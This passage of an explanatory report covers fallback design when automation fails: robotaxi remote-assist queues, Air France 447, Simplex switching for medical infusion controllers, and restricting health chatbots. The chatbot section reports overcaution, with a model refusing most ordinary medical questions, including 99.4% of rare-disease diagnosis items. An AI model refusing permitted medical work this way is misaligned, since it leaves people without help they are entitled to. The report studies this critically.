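An example with invented figures shows how quickly such a backlog can grow. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars and 10 remote assistants, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day each car asks for help about once an hour, which produces 10 requests a minute and leaves about five cars stopped at any time.

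Suppose that in a blackout each moving car reaches a dark traffic signal every three minutes and asks for confirmation at one in five of them, or once every 15 minutes. If all 600 cars were moving, they would make 40 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can answer. Cars would begin to wait. A waiting car makes no further requests, so the backlog would stop growing once the cars still moving asked for help only as fast as the assistants could provide it.

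If N is the number of cars, R the number of answers per minute and t the average number of minutes a car drives between requests, the number still moving settles at about R × t. Once the assistants are fully occupied, this gives

cars stopped ≈ N − R × t

average wait ≈ N/R − t

With 600 cars, 20 answers a minute and 15 minutes between requests, about 300 cars are stopped, each for about 15 minutes. The table compares this with other conditions for the same fleet.

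| Condition | Answers per minute | Minutes between requests | Cars stopped | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 60 | About 5 | 30 seconds |
| Blackout | 20 | 15 | About 300 | 15 minutes |
| Blackout, with each answer taking twice as long | 10 | 15 | About 450 | 45 minutes |
| Blackout, with cars asking less often | 20 | 40 | About 8 | Just over 30 seconds |

One car tested in the same blackout would get its answer in 30 seconds, and the fallback would pass the test. It would also pass with 200 cars, because they would make only about 13 requests a minute. At about 300 cars, demand reaches the assistants' capacity, and every car added beyond that eventually joins the queue. This would explain how a procedure could work in small outages and fail in a large one.

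The third row shows how a jam can sustain itself. If stopped cars block each other, assistants take longer to find each one a way out, so more cars stay stopped. The last row shows the benefit of reducing requests. Doubling the number of assistants would also help, but a company would have to keep them available even on days when almost nobody needs them. Cars could also have a time limit. A car that gets no answer within a minute could proceed as at a four-way stop if the intersection is clear, or leave the lane if it has room.

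In the model, requests are evenly spaced and assistants answer them in turn. Real requests arrive in bursts, so delays would begin somewhat earlier than the formula predicts. Congestion would also slow the moving cars and make their requests less frequent. Even with both effects, the basic problem remains that a shared cause makes every car need the same few people at once.

### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measured its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and less than four and a half minutes later the aircraft hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its final report (2012).

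The autopilot needed consistent airspeed readings, so it disconnected when they became unreliable. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and at about the same time the flight-control computers changed from "normal law" to "alternate law", a simpler set of rules for translating the pilot's stick movements into movements of the aircraft. In normal law, the computers prevent the nose from rising so far that the aircraft stalls, which is when the wings lose much of their lift. On this flight, alternate law did not include that protection, but an audible stall warning remained.

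The pilot who took control pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The blocked probes recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was outside its safe range of flight. The crew never recognized the stall. The pilot kept holding the nose up for most of the descent, although recovery required lowering it.

The warning became misleading. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped when the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated the other readings they needed as invalid below that speed. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it could raise the measured speed enough to restart the warning, which might make it seem like a mistake to the pilot.

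The BEA listed the crew's inappropriate control inputs and failure to recognize the stall among the causes. It also found that the pilots had received no training in flying manually at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there. But the design made their task harder, because one fault ended automatic control, removed the protection against a common handling error and took away the reading that pilots normally use to judge their margin above a stall. The crew still had displays of pitch (the angle of the nose) and altitude, but they had to interpret them while flying an aircraft that now responded differently.

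Keeping the stall protection on would not clearly have been safer, because it relied on some of the measurements that had become unreliable, and a false reading can make it push the nose down when it should not. A better handover might have given the crew more time. J3016 gives the example of a Level 3 car that loses a radar sensor, alerts the driver to take over and continues driving at reduced speed for several seconds. An aircraft could similarly hold its pitch and engine thrust, neither of which depends on the airspeed probes, while displaying a message that identifies the failure. That would probably have kept this aircraft close to level flight for the minute needed, though the same response could be dangerous near the ground.

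### When stopping or disconnecting is right

These cases are a biased sample because investigators examine crashes, while a taxi that stops and waits or a crew that takes over smoothly leaves little public record. The BEA reviewed more than a dozen earlier episodes of unreliable airspeed on similar Airbus aircraft, and the crews kept control in all of them. If the autopilot had kept following false airspeeds, some of those flights might have crashed.

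Some of the fallbacks in the taxi incidents were good. Cruise's car was right to brake hard for an object it could not identify, and the harm from dragging came when it moved again. Waymo's decision to take cars off the road made sense once the streets were congested, and treating a dark signal as a four-way stop is the correct rule for human drivers too. The failure came from requiring a prompt answer from a limited number of people.

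Stopping is a good default when the place is safe and somebody can deal with the vehicle before the delay causes harm. Disconnecting the automation hands control to a person, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack information, time or authority. The crew of Air France Flight 447 had the authority but too little time to understand what they were seeing.

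### What carries over to hospitals

The Cruise problem arises whenever a medical device uses a doubtful reading to choose its own fallback. Suppose the norepinephrine controller described earlier registers a fall in systolic pressure from 120 to 40 mmHg within seconds. The patient may be bleeding heavily, or the tubing from the arterial catheter may have come loose. More norepinephrine could help briefly if the patient is bleeding, but could be dangerous if the tubing is loose. A controller that decides between the two using only the arterial signal has the same problem as the Cruise taxi. It could instead hold the current rate, start an arm-cuff measurement and call the anesthesiologist, who can also feel the patient's pulse.

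A bedside clinician can often examine the patient without using the suspect system, which is an advantage over both cars and aircraft. Cruise's remote staff, for example, depended on the taxi's cameras. The advantage disappears when one nurse watches many patients through a central monitor, or when the patient is at home.

In the earlier example, each of the 40 infusion pumps needed a nurse once, so the queue eventually cleared. Manual control of a fast-acting drug creates recurring work, as the dark signals did in the blackout, so the same calculation applies. If 60 patients each need a three-minute dose adjustment every 15 minutes, the hospital would need 12 nurses who do nothing else, however quickly they answer the first round of alarms. It needs extra staff, a fallback that is safe with less frequent adjustment, or a way to avoid switching off all the devices at once.

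Hospitals should also keep the information and limits that a person needs separate from the module that may fail. In the norepinephrine system, the dose limits ran on the same laptop as the controller. The display should show which protections are no longer active, because a clinician used to a pump that rejects excessive doses may assume that it still does.

A patient who depends on a drug or a ventilator cannot wait the way a car parked outside traffic can. Such a patient is more like an aircraft in flight, which needs continuous control until it lands. Other medical uses tolerate interruption much better. A breast-screening program can often postpone a reading for a day, so its staff have time to investigate a fault before choosing a replacement.

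Airlines can also rehearse a failure in a simulator with the pilots who would have to handle it, and those pilots are already at the controls when it happens. A hospital device may fail during a shift change, in front of a temporary nurse who has never seen its manual mode. A fallback that requires expert action within a minute is therefore less likely to work on an ordinary ward than in a cockpit, and it failed even in the cockpit of Flight 447.

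Using Smith's distinction between attainable and expected conditions, a hospital can specify what a patient needs after a fault before it asks what the device can provide. For someone on norepinephrine, the expected condition might be uninterrupted drug flow, a working pressure reading and an anesthesiologist at the bedside within two minutes. If the device can only stop the pump and sound an alarm, the hospital should record that as a failure and connect a second pump before the next operation.

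## Deciding when to switch, and when to switch back

Under the decision rule given earlier, staff disable a module once a fault becomes probable enough. But an automatic device may have to act before anyone can estimate that probability. It also has to switch while its fallback can still help, because a backup that takes five minutes to raise blood pressure is of little use once the pressure is dangerously low. The Simplex architecture, a standard way to time the switch, relies only on whether the simpler controller could still keep the patient safe, so the device does not need to know whether the advanced module is faulty.

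### Controllers, states and switching conditions

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, a baseline controller and a decision module. The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has fully verified it. The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have checked that it keeps the system safe when it starts from any point in a known range. The decision module examines each action the advanced controller proposes and either passes it on or gives control to the baseline.

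According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed the Simplex architecture for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while a system was running. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) still use it in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, as the run-time layer of their plan for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose AI models.

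The design depends on a distinction between admissible and recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) defines both terms. An admissible state satisfies every safety limit now. A recoverable state is an admissible one from which the baseline controller can keep satisfying those limits. For example, a glucose level of 6.0 mmol/L is admissible. But suppose the patient has 2 excess units of insulin still to take effect, and each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L. Glucose will then fall to about 2.0 mmol/L even if the pump stops at once, so the state is not recoverable.

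Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, give a formal definition. Let s be the current state, a the proposed action and f(s, a) the state one time step later, and let β(s) be the action the baseline would take. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states with two properties:

- no state in R is unsafe;
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The decision module switches to the baseline whenever f(s, a) lies outside R. One example is a small simulated rover whose baseline brakes as hard as it can. Its stopping distance from speed v is v²/(2 × deceleration), which is 0.2 m at its top speed of 0.8 m/s. Adding a required gap of 0.2 m and an allowance of 0.01 m for blind spots gives 0.41 m. At top speed, the baseline therefore takes over if the next step would bring the rover closer than 0.41 m to an obstacle.

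In the original Simplex design, the advanced controller stayed off after a switch until a person re-enabled it. Phan and colleagues added an automatic return with a stricter condition. The rover's advanced controller regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, which leaves room for several more steps at top speed before another switch.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

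A Simplex system that starts in a recoverable state never enters an unsafe one, whatever the advanced controller proposes. The set of recoverable states, R, contains no unsafe states, so it is enough to show that every step keeps the system in R. The decision module allows the proposed action only if it leads to a state in R. Otherwise it substitutes the baseline's action, which by definition also leads to a state in R.

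The proof is short because it relies heavily on its assumptions. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists what developers must still show for a particular system, including that the parts do not fail together and that the decision module detects hazards early enough. The table applies the main assumptions to a norepinephrine infusion.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
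|---|---|
| The system starts in a recoverable state | The patient is already bleeding heavily when automatic control begins |
| The model predicts how the system behaves | Pressure falls faster than the designers thought possible |
| The decision module knows the state | The tubing from the arterial catheter has come loose |
| The baseline can act as planned | The backup syringe is empty |
| The decision module is correct and runs on time | Its software freezes during a calculation |
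| One fault does not disable several parts | Both controllers and the decision module run on one laptop |

In the infusion system described at the start, a decision module on the same laptop as the controller would not protect against a crash.

### A switching threshold for blood pressure

As an invented example, suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over each heartbeat, must stay at or above 60 mmHg. If the advanced controller fails, the pressure can fall by 2 mmHg a minute, and the baseline controller needs five minutes to halt the fall. The pressure can therefore drop by 10 mmHg after the switch, so the system must switch before the pressure falls below 70 mmHg. A pressure of 68 mmHg is still admissible, but it is no longer recoverable because it could fall to 58 mmHg before the baseline controller halts the fall.

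Real equipment needs a wider margin. If the sensor can read up to 4 mmHg too high, a reading of 74 may mean a true pressure of 70, so the threshold rises to 74. If the decision module checks the pressure once a minute, another 2 mmHg can disappear between checks, and the threshold becomes 76. In general,

threshold = floor + r × (d + c) + e

where r is the fastest possible fall per minute, d is the baseline's delay, c is the time between checks and e is the largest sensor error. Here that is 60 + 2 × (5 + 1) + 4 = 76.

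If the advanced controller regained control as soon as the reading passed 76, the system could switch controllers every minute for a patient whose pressure hovered there. Mehmood and colleagues prevent this by basing the return threshold on several steps of the worst possible change instead of one. With five steps, the return threshold in this example is 84. Even if the pressure then fell as fast as possible, the next switch would come at least five minutes after the return, as long as the sensor's error stayed constant.

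A waiting period helps when the error varies. The decision module could require readings to stay above 84 for ten minutes, so that a brief false peak, such as one from flushing the catheter, would not restore automatic control.

Both rules respond to the patient's pressure, not to the fault. If the advanced controller persistently gives too little norepinephrine, the pressure will fall again each time that controller regains control. With an accurate sensor, the pressure could repeatedly drop to 64 and recover all night without breaking the guarantee. It would be better to allow one automatic return and then keep the baseline in control until a clinician has found the cause. A system can also simulate the advanced controller's next several actions and return control only if none of them would trigger another switch. Phan and colleagues do this in their artificial pancreas, but the check is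 reliable only if the simulation is accurate.

### The cost of a wide margin

A higher threshold makes the guarantee easier to meet, but the baseline then takes over from a healthy module more often. Suppose a patient's pressure dips harmlessly once an hour under a healthy module, and the lowest readings are normally distributed with a mean of 82 mmHg and a standard deviation of 4 mmHg. The table shows how often the baseline would take over needlessly.

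| Design | Threshold | Needless switches per 1,000 patient-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect sensor, continuous checks | 70 | 1 |
| Sensor error of 4 mmHg | 74 | 23 |
| Sensor error and one check a minute | 76 | 67 |
| The same, but the baseline needs 8 minutes | 82 | 500 |

If each switch causes 6 harms per 10,000, as in the earlier example, the 67 needless switches cause about 0.04 harms. Suppose one real fault also occurs in the same 1,000 hours and would have a one-in-ten chance of harming the patient. The safeguard then prevents about 0.1 harms, more than it causes. With the slower baseline, the 500 needless switches cause about 0.3 harms, and patients would be better off without the safeguard. A faster baseline may therefore improve safety more than a better advanced controller.

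Switching needlessly also makes people distrust the system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes an automatic system that pulls F-16 fighters out of dives. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. During the system's development, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn it off.

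The designers therefore measured how late a recovery had to start to avoid seeming premature. Test pilots dived toward the ground and began a recovery when they felt they had to. From these tests, they decided that a recovery would not count as a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Pilots can also select smaller safety buffers for low-level flying and accept less protection. An infusion device could use a narrow margin while an anesthesiologist is watching and a wider one overnight, although someone would have to remember to change the setting.

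### The Neural Simplex artificial pancreas

Phan and colleagues tested their architecture in 2019 on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a safety result depends on the definition of safety. The patient consisted of three equations:

dG/dt = −p₁ · G − p₂ · I + p₃

dI/dt = −kₑ · I + (kₐ/V) · x

dx/dt = −kₐ · x + u

G is the patient's glucose level minus a reference of 7.8 mmol/L, I is the insulin concentration in the blood, x is the insulin under the skin, and u is the rate at which the pump delivers insulin. The other symbols are constants that differ between patients. The simulation covered only the insulin a person needs between meals, and the controller had exact values for G, I and x.

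The baseline controller gave no insulin (u = 0). Phan and colleagues counted a state as recoverable if glucose would never fall below 4.0 mmol/L with the pump off. To check this, the decision module simulated the patient without insulin until glucose began to rise, because glucose is lowest just before that point.

The advanced controller was a neural network that the researchers had deliberately undertrained. While the baseline was in control, the network kept calculating doses, but the patient did not receive them. The system simulated the result of each dose and retrained the network, with a large penalty for any dose that would have led to an unrecoverable state.

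To measure the effect of retraining, the researchers ran the network without the baseline or the decision module, from the same 1,000 starting points before and after.

| Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reached an unrecoverable state | 1,000 | 0 |
| Runs that lasted the full 500 steps | 0 | 1,000 |
| Average length in steps | 217 | 500 |
| Average score for glucose control | 824 | 2,402 |

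The retraining took place in a separate set of 10,000 runs. The baseline took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. The paper reports only 61 updates to the network. That is hard to reconcile with 250 takeovers, because the method retrains the network at every step while the baseline is in control.

The improvement is large, but the original controller failed every time, and both tests used the same kind of simulated patient. Retraining worked less completely on the rover, where it cut the runs that would have triggered a switch from 100 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) places Neural Simplex among designs that reduce unnecessary fallbacks but notes that Neural Simplex covers only low-level control. The newer design applies the idea to perception, where a learned system interprets sensor data.

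In a related experiment with a simulated pendulum, a network learned only from safe actions because the baseline's action replaced each unsafe proposal during training. In later tests, it proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs. Networks that trained on their own unsafe proposals, with penalties, proposed none. A controller trained behind a protective filter may therefore be especially dangerous when that filter is disabled.

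### High glucose and the empty recoverable region

Phan and colleagues give 4 to 11 mmol/L as the safe glucose range, but their definition of a recoverable state uses only the lower limit. A controller that never gave insulin would pass the safety test perfectly, though a real patient would eventually develop ketoacidosis. The training score penalized high glucose, so the retrained network probably did not behave this way, but the safety guarantee would not have prevented it.

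Adding the upper limit would leave the recoverable region empty, so the decision module could never allow the advanced controller to run. With no insulin left in the body, the first equation becomes dG/dt = −p₁ · G + p₃, and G settles at p₃/p₁. In someone who makes no insulin, that level would be well above 11 mmol/L, so the baseline would eventually break the upper limit from every starting point.

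The guarantee could instead cover a limited period. Klonoff and colleagues found that glucose rose by an average of 2.1 mmol/L an hour after pump suspensions. At that rate, it would take about an hour and a half to rise from 7.8 to 11 mmol/L. A typical patient could stay within both limits for that long with a pump that gives no insulin, but then something else would have to take over.

### Alternatives to a single switch

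A safety filter corrects individual actions without handing over control. At each step, it finds the safe action closest to the one the advanced controller proposed. In the blood pressure example, it might raise a proposed norepinephrine rate just enough to keep the pressure recoverable. Sarkar's insulin dose caps are a simple version of such a filter. The filter interferes less than a full switch, but a faulty controller could hold a patient close to the limit for hours without anyone noticing. An alarm for frequent corrections would reduce that danger.

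Hobbs and colleagues say filters eliminate the abrupt changes of a simple switch, but Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, warn that small fluctuations near a safety limit can turn the correction on and off rapidly. They add that the necessary calculation may fail or finish too late. A filter for a medical device would therefore still need its own fallback.

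Another approach removes the need to verify the baseline in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, have the baseline write a complete plan at every step, starting with the advanced controller's proposed action:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The baseline adds the actions that would follow if it had to bring the system to safety.
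3. The decision module simulates the whole plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the decision module stores it and carries out its first action.
5. If the plan is unsafe or the check takes too long, the decision module carries out the next action from the last safe plan.

Both controllers can make mistakes without endangering the system, because a checked plan is always available. The proof still requires an accurate model, a correct decision module and a safe initial plan. It also requires each plan to end in an action that the system can repeat forever. A landed drone can stay on the ground, but neither stopping insulin nor holding a fixed dose is safe forever. For a medical device, the final action would instead have to remain safe until a clinician arrives, and the guarantee would then depend on how long that takes.

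A device can also have several baselines. Jäger and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path. One baseline drove at 1.0 m/s and could recover from more positions, while the other drove at 1.5 m/s and usually recovered sooner. The advanced controller kept control as long as at least one baseline could recover after the controller's next action. During a recovery, the decision module could also switch from the slower baseline to the faster one.

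In simulation, the researchers reversed the steering for three seconds in 1,000 runs of each arrangement.

| Measure | Slower baseline | Faster baseline | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the path at the switch | 0.41 m | 0.39 m | 0.44 m |
| Average recovery time | 2.8 s | 2.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Largest distance from the path | 0.98 m | 0.96 m | 0.97 m |

All the runs stayed within the limit. Having both baselines let the advanced controller keep control longer, but only by 3 to 5 cm. In these simulations, the decision module checked just 0.05 seconds ahead, which was enough because the simulated robot followed the same equations as the safety analysis.

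The same setting failed badly on the physical robot. The researchers repeated the test on circular tracks with longer look-ahead times, which make the decision module switch earlier.

| Look-ahead | Largest distance from the path |
|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 0.94 m with either baseline alone, 1.11 m with both |
| 0.75 s | 0.68 m |

At half a second, only the arrangement with two baselines broke the limit. This happened when the system switched to the faster baseline during a recovery, so the extra fallback introduced a new way to fail. At 0.75 seconds, no arrangement broke the limit in 70 interventions, which is encouraging but still compatible with a failure rate of about 4%.

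Jäger and colleagues tested a robot with a learned advanced controller in three runs on an urban test track. A look-ahead of 0.6 seconds kept the robot within 0.41 m of its path, while the baselines intervened only about once per run. The researchers could tune the margin by watching the robot leave its path, but nobody can set a patient's margin that way.

### Applying the method to patients

Patients differ from one another far more than robots of the same model do. If one patient's pressure can fall by 4 mmHg a minute instead of 2, the threshold in the example rises from 76 to 88, and more than nine in ten of the harmless dips would trigger a switch. Using the worst case for everyone would make the device useless for most patients, but a threshold based on the average would remove the guarantee for the patients who most need it, those whose pressure can fall faster than average.

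Jäger and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem, because sharper bends made some positions harder to recover from. They calculated a separate recoverable region for each range of curvature and used only the regions that matched the path ahead. A medical device could do the same with groups of patients, if clinicians know the patient's group. Otherwise, a state counts as recoverable only if it is recoverable for every group the patient might belong to.

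Sometimes no single baseline works for all the groups. Suppose one person needs 1 unit of basal insulin an hour and another needs 0.5, each unit lowers glucose by 2 mmol/L, and both start at 7.8 mmol/L. The aim is to keep both between 4 and 11 mmol/L for an eight-hour night at one fixed rate. No rate can do this, because the first person needs at least 0.8 units an hour to stay below 11, while the second can have no more than about 0.74 without falling below 4. A rate of about 0.77 would work for seven hours, so the designers could promise to keep glucose in range for a shorter period or let each patient's clinician set the baseline.

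Delay makes the problem harder because the decision module must account for insulin that has not yet taken effect, which no ordinary sensor measures. Pumps estimate it from past doses, but this fails if the patient has also used an insulin pen. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that reconstructing a hidden state from past measurements and actions is error-prone, although their simulated controller did not have to do it.

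The two adults with severe low glucose in the trial by Thabit and colleagues may be real examples of these problems. The algorithm had already stopped their insulin, as the Neural Simplex baseline would, but the system could not directly measure the unusual activity or the accidental extra dose that probably contributed to the lows. A decision module using the same information could have classified both patients as recoverable until it was too late.

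The method suits treatments with a measurable danger, a reasonably good model of how fast it develops, and a baseline that works within minutes. Blood pressure control during surgery nearly meets these conditions, partly because an anesthesiologist can take over before the baseline's guarantee expires. The method does not suit a program that reads breast X-rays, because one misread image gives no warning of the next and there is no gradual decline to extrapolate.

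Even where Simplex fits, it adds software that can fail and that someone must test. Hobbs and colleagues advise against it when a simple controller can do the whole job. If a hospital found that the baseline alone kept patients' blood pressure within the target range, the hospital would do better to use the baseline all the time.

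## Restricting a language model that answers health questions

A switching rule like Simplex needs a measurement of the patient and a simpler controller that engineers have checked. A health chatbot usually has neither. It receives a typed message and cannot take the sender's blood pressure. Developers therefore restrict which questions it answers and how fully, in four main ways.

| Restriction | What changes | What the person receives |
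|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines the question | No medical content, perhaps a suggestion to see a doctor |
| Limited answer | The model leaves out restricted details | General guidance and a next step |
| Substitution | A weaker model or a set of fixed rules answers instead | A complete answer, possibly a worse one |
| Knowledge removal | Developers train the model without certain material | A normal answer, unless the missing material matters |

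A user might send this message at 2 a.m.: "My chest has felt tight for an hour and I feel sick. Is it heartburn? Can I take something and go back to bed?" The cause could be indigestion or a heart attack. Going back to bed could be fatal, so a useful answer has to change the user's plan.

### Refusing the question

A reply such as "I can't give medical advice" avoids false reassurance, which is its main merit, but it doesn't change the sender's plan, so someone who meant to take an antacid and go to bed may still do so.

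Some chatbots wrongly refuse medical questions much more often than others. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) tested an Anthropic model whose safeguards block some biology questions. The model refused a substantial share of the questions in six of their eight question sets.

| Question set | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Rare-disease diagnosis | 99.4% |
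| Pathology images | 41.5% |
| Research abstracts | 20.0% |
| US medical licensing exam | 17.4% |
| Specialist exams, text | 12.4% |
| Specialist exams, images | 8.0% |

Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the text questions. Most of the refused material was ordinary medicine. On the licensing exam, 92.3% of the refusals came from the basic science part. Rewording the rare-disease prompt more neutrally recovered only 9.3% of the refused cases.

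The study used exam questions, each asked once, before Anthropic narrowed its safeguards in August 2026, so it doesn't show how often patients meet a refusal now. Most of the questions that Fable 5 refused were also closer to basic science than the 2 a.m. message is.

Other models almost never refuse. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, counted explicit refusals among 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models. The refusal rate was 0.06% for GPT-5.4, 0.03% for o4-mini and zero for Gemini-3-Flash. The older GPT-4o had a rate of 0.44% overall but 2.0% in Zulu.

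A low refusal rate can also be a fault. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) gave models false medical evidence and found no refusals in a sample of 1,600 outputs. The evidence often misled the models, and they did not refuse even potentially hazardous questions.

### When no answer is safer than a poor one

Refusing can be the safest response when someone competent will take over. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a program intended to help staff in Rwandan health centers decide whom to see first. The program is a small text classifier, much simpler than a chatbot, that labels each case critical, urgent or routine based on the patient's own description in Kinyarwanda.

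An early version used a keyword matcher whenever no classifier was available. In a test, the matcher missed the large majority of critical cases and sent them to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere withholds the exact rates because they are not reproducible, as the script that produced them was never added to the project's code repository.

Bayizere then removed the matcher. If the classifier is missing, fails or takes too long, the program now returns an error with an instruction to triage by hand, and it records no urgency level or place in the queue. The reasoning is that nobody triages a patient the system has already triaged, so a wrong label also removes the check that might have corrected it. If the classifier runs but its confidence is low, the patient goes behind the critical cases and ahead of everyone else. Nobody has used the program with patients, so the case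 for this design rests mainly on this reasoning.

The error also appears only if the software detects the failure. Bayizere found that a model copied without its tokenizer, the component that converts text into units the model can process, loaded normally and then produced plausible probabilities for text it could not read. Bayizere recommends checking at start-up how the program encodes a known sentence.

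At home, nobody may be available to triage by hand. Suppose people with real emergencies write to a chatbot and follow its advice. Let h be the share who would get help in time without an answer, and m the share whom the chatbot would wrongly tell to wait. Without an answer, a share 1 − h are delayed. With one, a share m are delayed. No answer is therefore safer only if

m > 1 − h

The table shows how many out of 100 people are delayed. The values of h are invented, and the two values of m come from a study described below.

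| Setting | h | No answer | Answer, m = 17% | Answer, m = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health center where a nurse sees everyone | 98% | 2 | 17 | 50 |
| Home, with a nurse on the telephone | 70% | 30 | 17 | 50 |
| Home, with no clinician until morning | 30% | 70 | 17 | 50 |

In the health center, silence is better than either chatbot, which supports Bayizere's decision. When no clinician is available until morning, even a chatbot that misses half of emergencies is better than silence, if the people it warns can reach help. If the nearest hospital is a day away, those people also need to know what to do on the journey. A keyword matcher that missed 80% of emergencies would be worse than silence in all three settings.

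The middle row depends on how often chatbots miss emergencies, and the measurements conflict. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* describes a February 2026 study of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool. Researchers wrote 60 cases and tested 16 variants of each. The tool generally handled textbook emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it recommended less urgent care than needed in more than half of its responses to emergencies.

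Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that the published under-triage rate of 51.6% (33 of 64 responses) comes from only four cases. They gave the same four cases, without the variants, to six other leading models. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to follow the original exam-style instructions and choose one of four letters, and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in their own words.

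That second figure probably overstates the danger. Every free-text miss was advice to see a doctor the same day, which graders placed in the "within 24 to 48 hours" category. Format can also have the opposite effect. On a separate asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results make the 51.6% figure less reliable as a general estimate but do not show that the tool is safe.

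Withholding only the poor answers would be better, but a model's stated confidence is a bad guide to which answers are poor. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were, and reported high confidence every time. A rule that withheld low-confidence answers would have withheld none of these.

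### Giving a limited answer

A limited answer to the 2 a.m. message could be: "This could be a heart attack. Call emergency services now, and don't drive yourself. I can't advise you on medicines, but the person who answers can." It leaves out doses and a diagnosis, which the sender doesn't need before calling. The ChatGPT Health researchers likewise advise people with chest pain to seek care directly and not rely solely on a chatbot.

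Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text answers made the advice to seek more urgent care conditional on something the patient had to check or report. That is reasonable in a conversation, but this sender may fall asleep before replying, so the chatbot should give the instruction first and ask its questions afterward.

OpenAI trains its models to give limited answers through a method it calls safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models either to comply or to refuse, depending on the user's apparent intent. The newer method scores the answer itself. During training, each answer to a safety-related prompt earns a reward

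r = h × s

where h is now its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a general answer with a safe alternative scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the limited answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training by training two otherwise matched models. Human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The automated grading is less persuasive on helpfulness because its scale gives a hard refusal the lowest score by definition.

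The prompts came from ChatGPT traffic on subjects such as weapons, hate speech and private data, and included 620 on biological risks. They were not patients' health questions, and "safe" meant that the answer did not help anyone cause harm. By that standard, "It's probably heartburn, so take an antacid" could get the top safety score even if it missed an emergency. To use the method for health advice, a developer would have to count such a miss as a safety failure.

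HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, comes closer to measuring that. It has 5,000 conversations, which graders score against criteria written by 262 physicians (*Medmarks*, 2026). Emergency referral is one of its seven themes, and one subset uses 34 criteria for critical behaviors that several physicians validated. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a report by a Chinese developer, gives overall scores of 65.1 for the developer's own model and 63.3 for GPT-5.2-High. A gap that small is weak evidence of which model handles chest pain better, because a model can gain on the other six themes while missing more emergencies. A developer choosing a restriction should look at the emergency results separately.

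A model that sent everyone to the hospital would also score perfectly on a test that counted only missed emergencies. One version of Bayizere's classifier caught 97.5% of critical examples, but it also labeled 98% of urgent examples critical. AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health recommended too much urgency in 65% of non-urgent situations. One unnecessary ambulance call from a person with chest tightness at night does little harm. But if 10,000 people send similar messages and one in ten has an emergency, telling them all to call produces 9,000 unnecessary calls, which could delay the ambulances for the other 1,000.

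### Passing the question to a weaker model or fixed rules

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. A classifier screens each request, and if it detects restricted material, a less capable Claude model answers. Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it knowingly accepted many false alarms because misuse, such as developing a biological weapon, could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. An August update reduced biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, and the company expects far fewer switches on everyday questions about symptoms and lab results.

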